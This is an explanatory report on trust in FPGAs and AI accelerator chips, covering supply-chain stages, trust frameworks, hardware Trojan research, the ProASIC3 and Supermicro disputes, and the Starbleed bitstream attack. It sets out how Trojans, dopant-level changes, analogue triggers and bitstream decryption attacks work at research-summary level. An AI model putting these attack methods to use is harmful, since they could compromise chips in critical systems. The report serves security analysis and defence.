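# Trust in programmable and AI accelerator chips: supply-chain vulnerabilities and the ways proposed to establish trust

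## Programmable chips, AI accelerators and the grounds for trusting them

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic circuits the customer configures after it leaves the factory. An accelerator is a chip that speeds up particular computations, now mostly those of AI models. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind. Both kinds of chip pass through many companies, usually in several countries, before they reach the buyer. Because the chips come in sealed packages, the buyer has no easy way to check whether the circuits match the data sheet or whether someone along the route added something.

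Trusting a chip is partly a technical problem, because it depends on what tests and cryptography can establish about the chip. It is also a commercial and legal one, because buyers judge the company that sold the chip and the government that can give that company orders.

### How an FPGA works

In most chips the factory fixes the circuits permanently. An FPGA can be reprogrammed because it builds its logic out of small memories. Its basic element, the lookup table, stores the output for every possible combination of its inputs. A table with two inputs has four combinations, so it stores four bits, as in the textbook *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (2018). If those bits are 0, 0, 0, 1, the table acts as an AND gate and outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Changing the first bit to 1 turns it into an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 whenever the inputs match. A table with n inputs needs 2^n bits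 and can represent any logical function of those inputs. Large FPGAs have millions of these tables.

Each table usually comes with a flip-flop, which holds one bit from one tick of the chip's clock to the next. A circuit needs this memory to count or follow a sequence of steps. Wires run in channels between the blocks and meet at switchboxes, where further configuration bits connect or disconnect them. Many FPGAs also contain ready-made blocks for multiplying numbers and storing larger amounts of data (*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures*, 2025).

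An engineer describes a circuit in a hardware description language, and the FPGA maker's design software works out the table entries and wire connections that produce it. The finished design is the gateware, and the file that delivers it to the chip is the bitstream. Each bit sets part of the chip, such as a route or the contents of a table, according to *ARIANNA* (2025), a paper on FPGA circuitry embedded in other chips. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when powered off, so they reload the bitstream at every start from memory outside the programmable logic. Unless the chip checks the bitstream, anyone who can replace that file can replace the circuit without altering the silicon.

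### Processors, GPUs and fixed-function chips

An ordinary processor (CPU) has fixed circuits that carry out instructions from software, so new software can give it a new task without changing the circuits. A GPU works the same way but has many small cores running in parallel. This suits the large amounts of similar arithmetic in graphics and AI, and GPUs are widely used to train models. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) contains only the logic that one application needs. According to *FPGA Innovation Research in the Netherlands* (Alachiotis, van den Belt and colleagues, 2025), an ASIC offers the best performance and energy efficiency for its application, but designing one is slow and extremely costly.

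An FPGA lies between a general-purpose chip and an ASIC. It runs less efficiently than an ASIC made for the same job, but its owner can later reconfigure it as a different circuit. In the fullest policy study of these chips, the Atlantic Council's *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks* (2025), Andrew Kidd, Celine Lee and Bruce Schneier write that FPGAs are typically used for work that a general-purpose chip would do too slowly or inefficiently, in products that sell too few units to cover the cost of an ASIC. Alachiotis and colleagues write that engineers often use FPGAs instead of GPUs partly because data can stream into an FPGA directly from a network or optical link.

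The review *FPGA-based Acceleration for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) credits FPGA accelerators with superior performance for deep learning. However, it covers convolutional networks, which have long been used for image recognition, and its argument does not extend to training large language models.

### Where FPGAs are used, and for how long

FPGAs guide the Javelin anti-tank missile, fly in the F-35 fighter, help run the driver-assistance system of Volvo's EX90 and process signals in the Nokia equipment of AT&T's 5G network. In data centres they run some trained AI models with less delay or less power than a CPU or GPU, and they do much of the networking. The Atlantic Council reports that Microsoft has put them in most of its Azure data centres. The chipmaker AMD offers one of its newest FPGAs to designers of network switches as a single part that handles control and security and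 bridges different interfaces. An operator that does all its AI computing on GPUs may therefore still depend on FPGAs in the equipment that connects them.

The market is small, though. The Atlantic Council puts it at about $10 billion in a semiconductor industry of about $697.2 billion, which is a share of about 1.4 percent. The Council's figure of 0.02 percent is an arithmetic error.

FPGAs also stay on sale far longer than most chips, often for five to twenty-five years. Makers of factory controls, medical devices and aircraft certify a design once and want to keep buying the same part, and an old FPGA can take on a new task when its first one disappears. AMD made its final shipments of the Spartan II family at the end of 2024, after 25 years. Altera (2026), the other large FPGA maker, has extended support for several families through 2045. Converge Digest's *Altera Extends FPGA Product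 Lifecycles to 2045* reports that the extension excludes Agilex 7 devices with high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI accelerators also use, because that memory has a shorter life on the market.

The supplier can change over such a long period. Spartan II came from Xilinx, which AMD bought in 2022, so a customer who chose the part in 2003 because Xilinx made it ended up relying on AMD. A flaw in the silicon stays in every unit for as long as the machine containing it runs.

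### From licensed design blocks to field updates

The following routes, for an FPGA bound for a network switch and a GPU bound for an AI server, are typical of the industry, though individual products may differ in detail.

Both chips start at a design company, such as AMD or Altera for the FPGA and Nvidia or AMD for the GPU. Its engineers license finished design blocks, such as a memory controller or a network interface, from other firms. A rogue designer at one of those firms could hide an extra function in a block, and it would end up in every chip that contained the block. Electronic design automation software, from companies such as Cadence and Synopsys, turns the engineers' description into a layout of transistors. The Atlantic Council notes that chip designers usually lack full control over how the cloud versions of these tools are set up. Intel's *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated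 Circuits* (2020) treats insiders, design tools and third-party plug-ins as separate dangers. At this stage, the company's own staff, the block vendors, the toolmakers and anyone who had broken into their systems could all alter either chip.

The layout goes to a foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan for leading GPUs, where an attacker with access to the production data could add, delete or modify gates. A GPU's layout contains its whole circuit, whereas an FPGA's contains an array of blank tables and switches plus some fixed blocks, and the customer's circuit is added later. Equipment suppliers might also be a way in. The Atlantic Council raises the case of ASML, whose lithography machines print the patterns on the wafer and run on complex software, but it cites only an interview with one FPGA engineer and names no instance of a supplier being used this way.

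Contractors then cut the wafer into dies, test them and seal them in packages. Someone may also write identity numbers and keys into each chip at about this point, a step called personalisation. Packaging contractors, test houses and whoever handles the keys all have access to the chips. Packaging a data-centre GPU is a complex assembly job, because the processor die shares its package with stacks of memory from another manufacturer.

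The US National Security Agency began publishing reports on FPGA assurance in 2022 but did not publish its first on ASICs until 25 August 2026, according to the list on its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* page. The ASIC threat catalogue has 18 categories of compromise, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. Rambus, which sells security designs for chips, describes a threat model that runs from the first design requirements through tools, wafers, test, personalisation and packaging to delivery and user documentation. Most of it also applies to a GPU die, but the guidance chiefly covers packages with a single die. It puts multi-chip modules and three-dimensional packaging outside its main scope and excludes firmware and software entirely. It therefore covers the parts of an AI accelerator built like current GPUs, but offers little for the assembled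 package or the code that runs on it.

Next a manufacturer mounts the chip on a board and builds the board into a switch or server. Bloomberg reported in 2018 and again in 2021 that Chinese agents had tampered with servers from the American company Supermicro at this stage. A report by TAME, a forum on trusted microelectronics, calls the earlier article heavily disputed. The Atlantic Council argues that the incident demonstrates that such attacks are feasible, since nobody can rule it out even in hindsight. This does not follow, because being unable to rule out an attack shows how little investigators can see inside a finished board and leaves open whether anyone has carried one out.

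During shipping, distributors, freight handlers and any state agency able to open a parcel can also get access to the chip. TAME lists interdiction, in which someone compromises a device on its way to the customer, and counterfeit parts, an older and more ordinary problem.

At this point the GPU is ready for use, but the FPGA goes through a second design cycle at the switch maker, whose engineers write gateware using blocks they have licensed and the FPGA vendor's design software. Every danger of the first cycle returns, and attacks take less effort because the attacker needs to change only a file. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), the FPGA volume for the most sensitive systems, lists as separate threats a compromised third-party block, an altered design suite, a swapped configuration file, and the alteration of a whole device family while the vendor is still designing it. One industry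 participant told Atlantic Council researchers that injecting code into gateware is easier than getting into TSMC. This is a single anonymous opinion, but it is consistent with the difference in what each attack requires.

Both products continue to change after installation. The FPGA can receive a new bitstream, and the GPU receives new firmware, the software that runs its built-in control processors, along with new drivers on the host computer. The vendor's release staff could alter the product through these updates, as could anyone who had stolen the vendor's signing keys or gained administrator rights on the machine. Inspecting the chip on delivery cannot cover code installed later. In NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (September 2026), participants from industry, universities and government called for security evidence that covers the whole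 life of a chip, up to its disposal. They also said the field still lacks common terminology.

### Layers of vulnerability, and the question of intent

A vulnerability is a deliberate or accidental flaw that an attacker can exploit. An Atlantic Council study sorts FPGA vulnerabilities into hardware, gateware and related software. Hardware vulnerabilities are in the physical chip, and the owner can usually only work around them. Gateware vulnerabilities are in the design that the owner loads onto the chip, and a corrected bitstream can remove them. The study's software category mainly covers the cloud systems that chip designers use, because the study excludes attacks on machines that combine FPGAs with other chips, as AI servers do. For accelerators, the software layer must also include firmware and drivers, and GPUs have no gateware layer.

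The upper layers depend on the lower ones. Many FPGAs offer secure boot, which checks at each start that the gateware is authentic, but someone who has altered the circuits that perform this check may be able to get any gateware past it.

Vulnerabilities also differ in how they came about. A backdoor is a hidden means of access or control deliberately placed in any of the three layers. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to the circuitry itself, with a trigger that activates it and a payload that does the harm. A Trojan whose payload unlocks protected memory is also a backdoor, but one that only shuts the chip down on a certain date is not. A secret password in the firmware is a backdoor but not a Trojan, because it leaves the circuitry unchanged.

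Spectre and Meltdown, the processor flaws that became public in January 2018, fall outside the deliberate categories because they came from apparently innocent design decisions. They exposed data on almost every processor then in use, and the Atlantic Council cites them to show how much damage a planted vulnerability might do. They are good evidence of the scale of harm, but not of how often anyone plants a vulnerability. The study's example of a software attack is a 2024 intrusion into the servers of Microchip Technology, which makes FPGAs for defence and aerospace. The company's factories had to run at reduced capacity, but nothing in the account suggests that the intruders changed a chip.

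Deliberate vulnerabilities are hard to tell from accidental ones because a competent attacker will disguise them as ordinary flaws. Schneider and Sherman (2021), in *Bases for Trust in a Supply Chain*, reserve the term supply chain attack for one that exploits a vulnerability the attacker introduced during development or manufacture. Preparing such an attack takes longer than exploiting an existing bug and carries a higher risk of discovery, though the disguise lowers that risk. Large systems already contain many exploitable bugs, but Schneider and Sherman give three reasons an attacker might still introduce a new one: some systems are out of reach once they are in service, one insertion spreads to every unit, and a well-hidden vulnerability will still be there when the attacker needs it. All three reasons apply to chips, and the first applies especially to chips in missiles and satellites.

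Users first respond to an accidental flaw and a disguised backdoor in much the same way, by patching the vulnerability or isolating the device. But the two imply very different things about the supplier, and examining the chip alone may not show whether the vulnerability was deliberate.

### Three dimensions of trust

In autumn 2019 Intel asked the Lawfare Institute, an American publisher on law and national security, to convene experts on how to judge whether hardware and software are trustworthy. Intel paid for the work, though the group states that neither Intel nor anyone else had editorial control. *How Can One Know When To Trust Hardware and Software?* (Rosenzweig and Wittes, 2022) summarises the result and defines a trustworthy artifact as one that "does what is expected of it and nothing more".

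A test can confirm that a chip multiplies correctly, but confirming that it does nothing more is harder, because the tester would have to rule out every other behaviour. Even a circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years, and could still miss triggers that respond to a sequence of inputs.

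The group divides the grounds for trust into three dimensions:

- **Technical performance.** Has the manufacturer designed and built the product competently and openly, so that it withstands attack from inside and outside, and have its suppliers done the same?
- **Corporate governance.** Does the manufacturer have some reason to give itself, or another party, access and control that the user does not know about?
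- **Policy and law.** What protects the making and running of the product against improper intervention, and who decides which interventions are proper?

The questions are separate because a supplier can do well on one and badly on another. A skilled company that doesn't want to spy on its customers may work under a government that can force it to, and an honest company in a well-governed country may write bad firmware.

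The framework's four principles are that evaluators should seek as much transparency as possible, hold the people who sell a product accountable for it, prefer independent assessment to the manufacturer's own, and prefer provable evidence from analysis to signs that nobody can verify. The group did not think that a conclusive assessment would ever be feasible, and offered its checklist as a way of comparing products. The bibliography it published during the project, Lawfare's *Trusted Hardware and Software*, contains a blunter warning that spending on risk often makes a system seem safer without reducing the risk.

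### What kind of evidence each ground supplies

Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, and Justin Sherman belonged to the working group. Their 2021 essay distinguishes axiomatic, analytic and synthesized bases for trust, according to where a belief about a system comes from.

An axiomatic basis for trust consists of beliefs about a system's behaviour that users have "accepted without evidence derived from the system itself". Such beliefs can rest on the maker's home country, reputation, certificates or fear of prosecution. An analytic basis "uses the system itself", either by running it on chosen inputs or by proving properties from a description of its construction. A synthesized basis justifies trust in a whole from trust in its parts and in "whatever glue enables their interaction". A hardware example is split fabrication, in which different manufacturers carry out different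 steps in making a chip, so that corrupting one of them achieves less.

Schneider and Sherman consider axiomatic bases the weakest, because facts about a developer are not enough to conclude anything about how its product behaves. They see some use in accountability, since a company that must answer for its product has reason to police its suppliers, including those its own country's regulators cannot reach. Another axiomatic defence is to buy from many suppliers and choose at random which units to install. This does little for buyers of leading AI accelerators, who have only a few possible sellers, most of them dependent on the same foundry.

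Analytic evidence has its own gaps. Testing can reveal specific misbehaviour but can never show that none is possible. Formal proof works only on designs of limited size, requires details of the internals that a vendor may refuse to share, and misses the problem if the evaluator proved the wrong property. The unit that evaluators inspect may also differ from the units that customers receive. Rosenzweig and Wittes are more confident in analytic evidence, describing analytic criteria as "capable of definitive measurement" and axiomatic ones as indicative of trustworthiness but not conclusive. The older essay is the safer guide for chips because it does not treat analysis as definitive.

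The terms and their meanings also vary between authors. In 2017 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had used a similar set of three terms, with "synthetic" as the middle one, and counted recorded provenance as analytic evidence. Under Schneider and Sherman's definitions, a record of who made a chip is an axiomatic ground, however carefully it is kept, because it is a fact about the chip's makers.

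Two of the three Lawfare dimensions, trust in a company's governance and trust in a country's laws, are axiomatic by definition. The technical dimension spans more than one of these bases, because it covers both tests of the product and the manufacturer's general competence.

Schneider and Sherman model the supply chain as a tree, with raw wafers, design blocks and tools as the leaves and the finished product as the root. In theory, an evaluator only needs to establish trust in a set of nodes that cuts every path from the leaves to the product, and then ensure that nothing downstream compromises it. For the GPU in the example, the cut might consist of the packaged processor, its memory and its firmware. The evaluator would still have to show that packing, transport and updates had not compromised them. In practice, tests on a finished part miss things that tests on its components would reveal,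 so evaluators work back towards the leaves until a supplier declines to tell them more.

### The framework applied to FPGAs

The Atlantic Council follows the Lawfare group in treating a security risk as anything that lowers the customer's confidence that an FPGA will do only what the customer expects. It then rates the three dimensions by how far firms could realistically build trust in each.

The study rates technical measures highest, as they are generally feasible at some extra cost. Trust in a supplier's governance is also feasible, but it requires long engagement and audits of the organisation, costs a good deal and brings less benefit. For policy and law, the study compares China, Taiwan and the United States on the World Bank's governance indicators, which include the rule of law and regulatory quality. China scores lower in general, and the study concludes that trust based on policy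 and law is less feasible for suppliers operating there and reasonably feasible elsewhere. It also finds that most FPGA firms invest too little in all three dimensions and prioritise low cost.

The ranking is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The favourable verdict on technical measures rests on two interviews and on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST about cybersecurity in semiconductor manufacturing. Such guidance can make a factory harder to break into, but it is not evidence that a test would find a Trojan in a finished chip. The World Bank scores describe whole countries, so they cannot distinguish a careful factory from a careless one in the same city. In Schneider and Sherman's terms, they are an axiomatic ground for trust.

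The study advises the US government against a general ban on Chinese firms in the FPGA supply chain, outside military and other highly sensitive uses, on the expectation that technical solutions will remove most of the security risk. It also recommends that the government fund research into better ways of verifying FPGAs.

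## Malicious circuits added in design or manufacture

Every program on a machine, including security software, runs on the chip's circuits, so a malicious circuit can defeat software that contains no mistakes. In *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues called this a fundamental advantage for the attacker, because a defender has no layer below the hardware from which to observe it.

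A malicious circuit, or hardware Trojan, needs to stay inactive while engineers test the chip and work later on demand. Its trigger usually monitors a few wires for a rare event, then activates the payload, which may leak an encryption key, shut the chip down or give an ordinary program the powers of the operating system. According to *DELTA* (2022), a paper on analogue Trojans, how well a Trojan avoids detection depends mainly on its trigger.

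Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) point out in *A2* that a more elaborate trigger is harder to set off by accident but has a larger effect on the surrounding circuit, so inspection and electrical measurement are more likely to reveal it. Some Trojans have no trigger. Their payload is always active and escapes notice because its effects look normal.

### The arithmetic of concealment

If one particular value of a 64-bit input triggers a malicious circuit, a random input has a 2^-64 chance of triggering it. Testing all 2^64 values at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

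Shorter runs are unlikely to hit the trigger. With N random inputs, the chance of hitting it at least once is 1 − (1 − 2^-64)^N, or about N / 2^64 when N is much smaller than 2^64. Testing a billion inputs a second for a full day gives a chance of roughly one in 210,000.

| Bits the trigger compares | Chance per random input | Time to try every value at a billion a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 6 × 10^-8 | 0.02 seconds |
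| 32 | 2 × 10^-10 | 4.3 seconds |
| 48 | 4 × 10^-15 | 3.3 days |
| 64 | 5 × 10^-20 | 585 years |
| 128 | 3 × 10^-39 | 10^22 years |

Short triggers are easier to set off than they look. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) describes a Trojan that University of Florida researchers planted in an encryption circuit and that responds to one three-byte sequence. The article puts the odds of an accidental match at six in a hundred million per clock cycle, low enough to survive routine testing. But random bytes fed to a finished chip at a billion a second would set it off about sixty times a second. Such a trigger would escape only testers who use slow software simulation or choose their inputs for other purposes.

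A thousand test machines working in parallel would try every value of a 64-bit trigger in seven months, and a million would do so in about five hours. The attacker can respond by lengthening the trigger, since each extra bit adds only a gate or two and doubles the tester's work. The tester also doesn't know which wires the trigger uses. King and colleagues calculate that a processor with 16 registers and 80 kilobytes of cache has at least 2^655,872 internal states, and a trigger could depend on any of them.

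A trigger can also be a counter. A 56-bit counter that advances a billion times a second takes about 2.3 years to fill, far longer than a factory test, but an ordinary counter resets whenever the chip loses power.

All of this applies to testers who feed inputs to a chip and check the outputs. But an engineer who can read the design may notice the comparison circuit or the counter, whatever its width.

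### Where an attacker could insert a Trojan

The vendor of a licensed design block is in the easiest position to add a Trojan. Its engineers write the block in a hardware description language, know what every signal means and can insert a Trojan in a few dozen lines. The chip company's ordinary checks are a poor defence because they mostly test the functions the block should have. *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness*, a paper on checking such blocks, says these checks are unlikely to find deliberately hidden functions. However, the customer receives the design before manufacture and can analyse it, at least where the vendor supplies readable code.

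Compromised design software could affect every chip designed with it, but the attacker must write code that recognises a worthwhile target in designs they have never seen. Engineers can also compare the design before and after each step using equivalence checking, which mathematically proves that two descriptions of a circuit behave identically. This offers little protection if the compromised supplier also provides the checking tool. Reimann, Sisejkovic and Leupers, in *Integrity at Every Link*, therefore call for open-source checking tools that outsiders can verify.

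An insider at the design company may know the test plan. Yang and colleagues assume that a foundry attacker does not know which tests the customer will run, and so needs a sophisticated trigger. An insider who has seen the tests could choose a simpler trigger that none of them would activate.

The foundry receives only the layout, a file of unnamed geometric shapes. Reimann and colleagues distinguish Trojans that require the attacker to reverse-engineer the design from those that do not. Reverse engineering lets the attacker build a Trojan with a controllable trigger and a serious effect, while a Trojan inserted without understanding the circuit is cruder.

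Researchers have disagreed about how hard it is to insert a Trojan at the foundry. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues thought that finding space and wiring for extra gates in a finished layout could be impractical, and that microscopy would easily reveal them. Yang and colleagues then easily found room in a layout that was already 80 percent full. In 2022 a team at Tallinn University of Technology took the role of a single rogue engineer at a chip factory. According to Eurasia Review's *Threat Of Hardware Trojan Horses Is Bigger Than Thought*, the team inserted four Trojans in just over an hour, not counting the time spent developing its method, using everyday design software and a procedure that engineers normally use for late repairs.

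Matthew Hicks, one of the A2 researchers, still considers the design stage much easier to attack. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, he said he expected attackers to target design blocks first and foundries later. Foundries are attractive to attackers because changes made there come after every check on the design, so only examining the finished silicon can reveal them.

### Malicious processors, 2008

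King and colleagues modified Leon3, an open-source processor, and ran it with Linux on an FPGA. In one version, a chosen sequence of bytes passing through the processor switched off the protection that keeps ordinary programs out of the operating system's memory. This change added 959 logic gates to the original 1,787,958, an increase of 0.05 percent.

Another version added 1,341 gates, an increase of 0.08 percent, and let the processor run hidden instructions that arrived in a network packet. The team used it to log in to any account with a password it had chosen. An earlier Trojan from IBM researchers, at 406 gates, could only leak one kind of encryption key. The Illinois circuits could support many attacks because most of the payload was software.

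The best clue to the Trojan's presence was a loss of speed. Benchmark programs ran 13 percent slower while the hidden code stayed active. A quick attack that then removed itself slowed them by 1.34 percent, compared with 1.32 percent for an intruder who did the same things with the real password. The Trojan's 1,341 extra gates would also make up a smaller share of a larger chip, about one in 750,000 in a processor with a billion gates. Because the team edited the design code, its results apply to a rogue designer or block vendor and don't show that a foundry could do the same.

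### Altered doping, 2013

Manufacturers make transistors by adding small amounts of impurities, called dopants, to regions of the silicon. Changing the type of dopant in part of a transistor can leave the transistor permanently on or off without changing the wires or its outline. Becker and colleagues first presented this idea in 2013 and used it to insert Trojans without adding any components.

Their main target was a design derived from the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator turns 256 bits of internal state into 128-bit numbers, which software uses as encryption keys. The researchers fixed all but 32 of the state bits at values known only to the attacker. The attacker then has 2^32 possible outputs to try instead of 2^128, and can try them all in about four seconds at a billion guesses a second. The output passed NIST's standard statistical tests and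 looks random to everyone else, because the generator scrambles its state with strong encryption.

The researchers report that the change affects four of the 32 transistors in each of 224 storage cells, about 900 transistors in all. The altered chip also passes its built-in self-test. The test compares only a 32-bit checksum, so an attacker can search in simulation for fixed values that produce the correct one. Intel had left out conventional test ports because they might weaken the generator's security, so the self-test was the only functional check an attacker had to defeat.

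Becker and colleagues considered the change extremely difficult to find by photographing the chip. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues replied within a year in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014). They stripped a test chip built on the same principle down to its contact layer and could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and underlying silicon under an electron microscope. This took up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer would need. Inspectors can therefore detect a dopant Trojan if they are willing to destroy the chip and think to examine that layer.

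### The analogue trigger A2, 2016

Yang and colleagues replaced the digital trigger with a capacitor, a component that stores charge. Each time a chosen wire changes value, the capacitor gains a little charge, which leaks away between changes. Ordinary software changes the wire too rarely to fill the capacitor, but a program written for the purpose changes it fast enough. The payload then flips the one bit that marks a program as privileged.

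This gives the attacker the equivalent of a counter with almost no circuitry. The trigger takes as little as one gate, while a digital version that the team built for comparison took 91 cells. The trigger measures about 6.4 by 2 micrometres on a chip of 2.1 square millimetres. The team had the chip manufactured, and the attack worked on all ten samples at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Five ordinary benchmark programs did not set off the trigger.

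The trigger had little measurable effect on power or timing. It used at most half a microwatt in a processor that draws more than six milliwatts when idle, and it delayed the wire by about 1.2 picoseconds, or 0.03 percent of a clock cycle. (The paper gives 0.33 percent, an arithmetic slip.) Checks on the design code cannot find the trigger, because the foundry adds it after that code is finished and because it relies on analogue behaviour that digital simulators do not model.

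The team chose and laid out the victim processor itself, so it knew which wire and which bit to use, whereas a foundry engineer would have to work them out. The processor was also far simpler than a modern GPU. *R2D2* (2018) later described a defence, a monitor that raises an alarm when selected signals change abnormally often, and reported a test on a manufactured chip containing an analogue Trojan. Such a monitor protects only the signals chosen by its designer.

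Hicks has since described a refinement by his group, in which the trigger depends on slight differences in analogue properties between individual chips. A sequence that activates the Trojan in one machine may do nothing in another that also contains it, so a buyer who learns of the attack and tries to reproduce it could wrongly conclude that the chip is clean.

### Trojans in clockless circuits, 2026

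Most chips keep time with a central clock. In asynchronous circuits, the parts instead signal to each other when data is ready. Sakib, Smith and Srinivasan (2019) note in *Formal Modeling and Verification of PCHB Asynchronous Circuits* that one such style, the precharge half buffer (PCHB), has been used in several commercial products because it uses little power and tolerates difficult conditions.

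North Dakota State University announced on 29 May 2026 that its researchers and colleagues at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville had designed three Trojans for PCHB circuits (NDSU, 2026). All three stay dormant until someone supplies an abnormal input, and can then leak secrets such as encryption keys. PCHB circuits usually carry each bit on two wires, one for 0 and one for 1, so some combinations of signals never occur in correct operation.

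Unlike the 64-bit trigger, a trigger that responds only to illegal inputs has no chance of firing on a legal one, so even centuries of legal tests would not reveal it. A tester who includes illegal inputs might find it quickly. The researchers' own detection method, which includes them, proves properties of the design mathematically. It found every Trojan in 28 designs, the largest of which were 2048-bit encryption circuits.

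NDSU describes the added hardware as negligible but gives no gate count. It also says the Trojans evade every existing security check, which is hard to assess without knowing which checks the team ran. The team got its perfect detection score on Trojans it had planted itself, so it knew what was there. The method works on designs before manufacture, so it would not catch a change made at the foundry.

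### The ProASIC3 dispute

These demonstrations show that Trojans are possible. Evidence that anyone has used one in a product is much weaker, and the two best-known cases are disputed.

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA family with military customers. Its maker, Actel, was by then part of Microsemi. The researchers found undocumented functions on the chip's test interface and recovered the secret key that unlocked them by measuring the chip's emissions while it ran. With the key, they reported, an attacker could read out the customer's configuration, replace the stored keys or permanently damage the chip. They located the backdoor in the silicon itself, so no update could remove it from chips already in service.

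Microsemi replied that it could neither confirm nor deny the findings because the researchers had not given it details of their set-up or access to their equipment. It denied designing any feature that would bypass a customer's security, but acknowledged an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis. The company said this facility was disabled in all shipped chips and could be opened only with the customer's passcode, and that customers could disable passcode access completely.

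Both sides accept that the chip contains a powerful test facility, but they disagree about who can access it. Skorobogatov and Woods treated the key they recovered as separate from the customer's passcode, which would mean that the passcode did not control access. If Microsemi is right, someone with the right equipment can extract a passcode from the chip, which is a serious weakness but not a backdoor.

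Factory test modes are a common source of this ambiguity. Jason Oberg of the security company Cycuity told Semiconductor Engineering that chips have a manufacturing mode in which everything is open and a production mode in which everything is locked, and that an adversary who can turn manufacturing mode back on has a backdoor. Whether the ProASIC3 function is a backdoor depends on what Actel's engineers intended, which measurements of the chip cannot settle. The case does show that outsiders could reach undocumented functions in a security-sensitive FPGA. The company describes the function as its own test facility, so its presence is not evidence of tampering at a factory, though some press coverage blamed Chinese manufacture.

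### The Supermicro reports

In October 2018, Bloomberg alleged that Chinese spies had added tiny components to Supermicro server motherboards during manufacture in China, and that the operation had reached almost 30 American companies, including Amazon and Apple. Amazon, Apple and Supermicro all strongly denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Outside investigators hired by Supermicro reported in December 2018 that they had found no malicious hardware on its boards.

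Bloomberg published a broader account in February 2021, alleging, among other things, that code hidden in the chips that control start-up had made Pentagon servers send data to China. Supermicro rejected this account too.

Nobody has produced one of the allegedly altered boards for independent examination. This counts against the 2018 story more than it would against a dopant Trojan, because anyone holding the board could photograph an added component and compare the board with its design. The alleged victims also included some of the best-equipped technology companies in the world. The articles rely on anonymous sources, so they establish only that those sources made the allegations. Even if the 2018 article were accurate, it would describe an implant on a board, not a Trojan inside a chip.

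Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe the US National Security Agency intercepting servers and routers in transit and installing covert implants. The Atlantic Council cites a 2025 Reuters report that analysts had found undocumented communication devices in Chinese-made solar power inverters. Such devices can have an innocent purpose, and neither case involves altered circuitry within a chip.

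### Whether anyone has confirmed a foundry Trojan

No one has publicly confirmed that a foundry inserted a malicious Trojan into a commercial product. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no one had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. Reimann and colleagues later described practical cases as "not conclusively documented". They mention the claim that Trojans in a Syrian defence system caused its radar to miss an air strike, but say it is hard to confirm that the system contained any. The Florida and North Dakota researchers built the Trojans they described in 2026.

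John Hallman of Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that there are no documented cases "in an open forum", and added that hardware companies discuss them much less than software companies do.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that Trojans are absent, because few people are in a position to find one. King and colleagues, citing a magazine article from 2000, report that reverse-engineering a single chip costs up to $250,000 and takes up to a week, and the process destroys the chip. If a foundry put a Trojan in the master pattern for a whole product, one careful dissection could reveal it. If the foundry altered only one chip in a hundred, an inspector who dissected ten at random would have just under a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.99^10) of picking an altered one, at a cost of up to $2.5 million. The inspector would also need the original layout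 for comparison, and normally only the design company and its contractors have it. A design company that found a Trojan in its own product would have strong commercial reasons to keep quiet.

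## Attacks on the gateware that configures an FPGA

An attacker needs access to a design team or a factory to put a Trojan into silicon, but can give an FPGA much the same malicious circuit years after delivery by altering its bitstream. Reloading a clean bitstream removes the change. To prevent such tampering, FPGA makers have built encryption and authentication into their chips for more than two decades, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around both.

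### From source code to a configured chip

Synthesis software turns code in a hardware description language into a netlist, a list of lookup tables, flip-flops and other elements with the connections between them. Placement software then assigns each element to a position on the chip, and routing software chooses wires short enough for signals to arrive within one clock cycle. A final program encodes these choices as a bitstream.

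When the FPGA powers up, a small fixed circuit called the configuration engine reads the bitstream. The file opens with commands that prepare the chip, continues with the data that fills the lookup tables and sets the switches, and ends with commands that start the design. An ordinary checksum catches accidental errors but doesn't stop an attacker, who can alter the file and compute a matching checksum.

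Encryption and authentication protect against deliberate attacks. Encryption scrambles the file under a secret key that the owner stores on the chip, either in battery-powered memory or in fuses that can be written only once. Someone who copies the encrypted file cannot clone the product, study the design or extract passwords and keys from it. Authentication makes the chip reject any file that the key holder did not produce, which keeps out Trojans and configurations that would short-circuit and destroy the chip. Some owners need only one of the two. Open-source gateware is already public, for example, but its owner still wants the chip to reject altered versions.

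Neither protection helps if the design already contained a Trojan when the owner encrypted and signed it.

### Starbleed

*The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) describes an attack that breaks both protections on the 7-series FPGAs made by Xilinx, now part of AMD. The 7-series brought in about 35 percent of Xilinx's revenue in 2018.

The attack, known as Starbleed, relies on two design mistakes. The configuration engine carries out commands from the encrypted part of the file before checking that the file is authentic. The chip also uses a mode of encryption that lets someone without the key change chosen bits of the decrypted text, though this scrambles the block before them. The researchers used these mistakes to send decrypted data to a register that anyone can read and that keeps its contents when the chip rejects the file and resets. Each attempt revealed 32 bits and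 took 7.9 milliseconds. Recovering the whole design of one Kintex-7 chip, part of the 7-series, took 3 hours and 42 minutes, and the largest Kintex-7 would take about ten hours.

The other mistake broke the chips' authentication. The key for the authenticity check is inside the encrypted file, and nothing verifies that key separately. An attacker who can use the chip to decrypt data can also use it to construct validly encrypted data, and then supply their own key and a matching check value.

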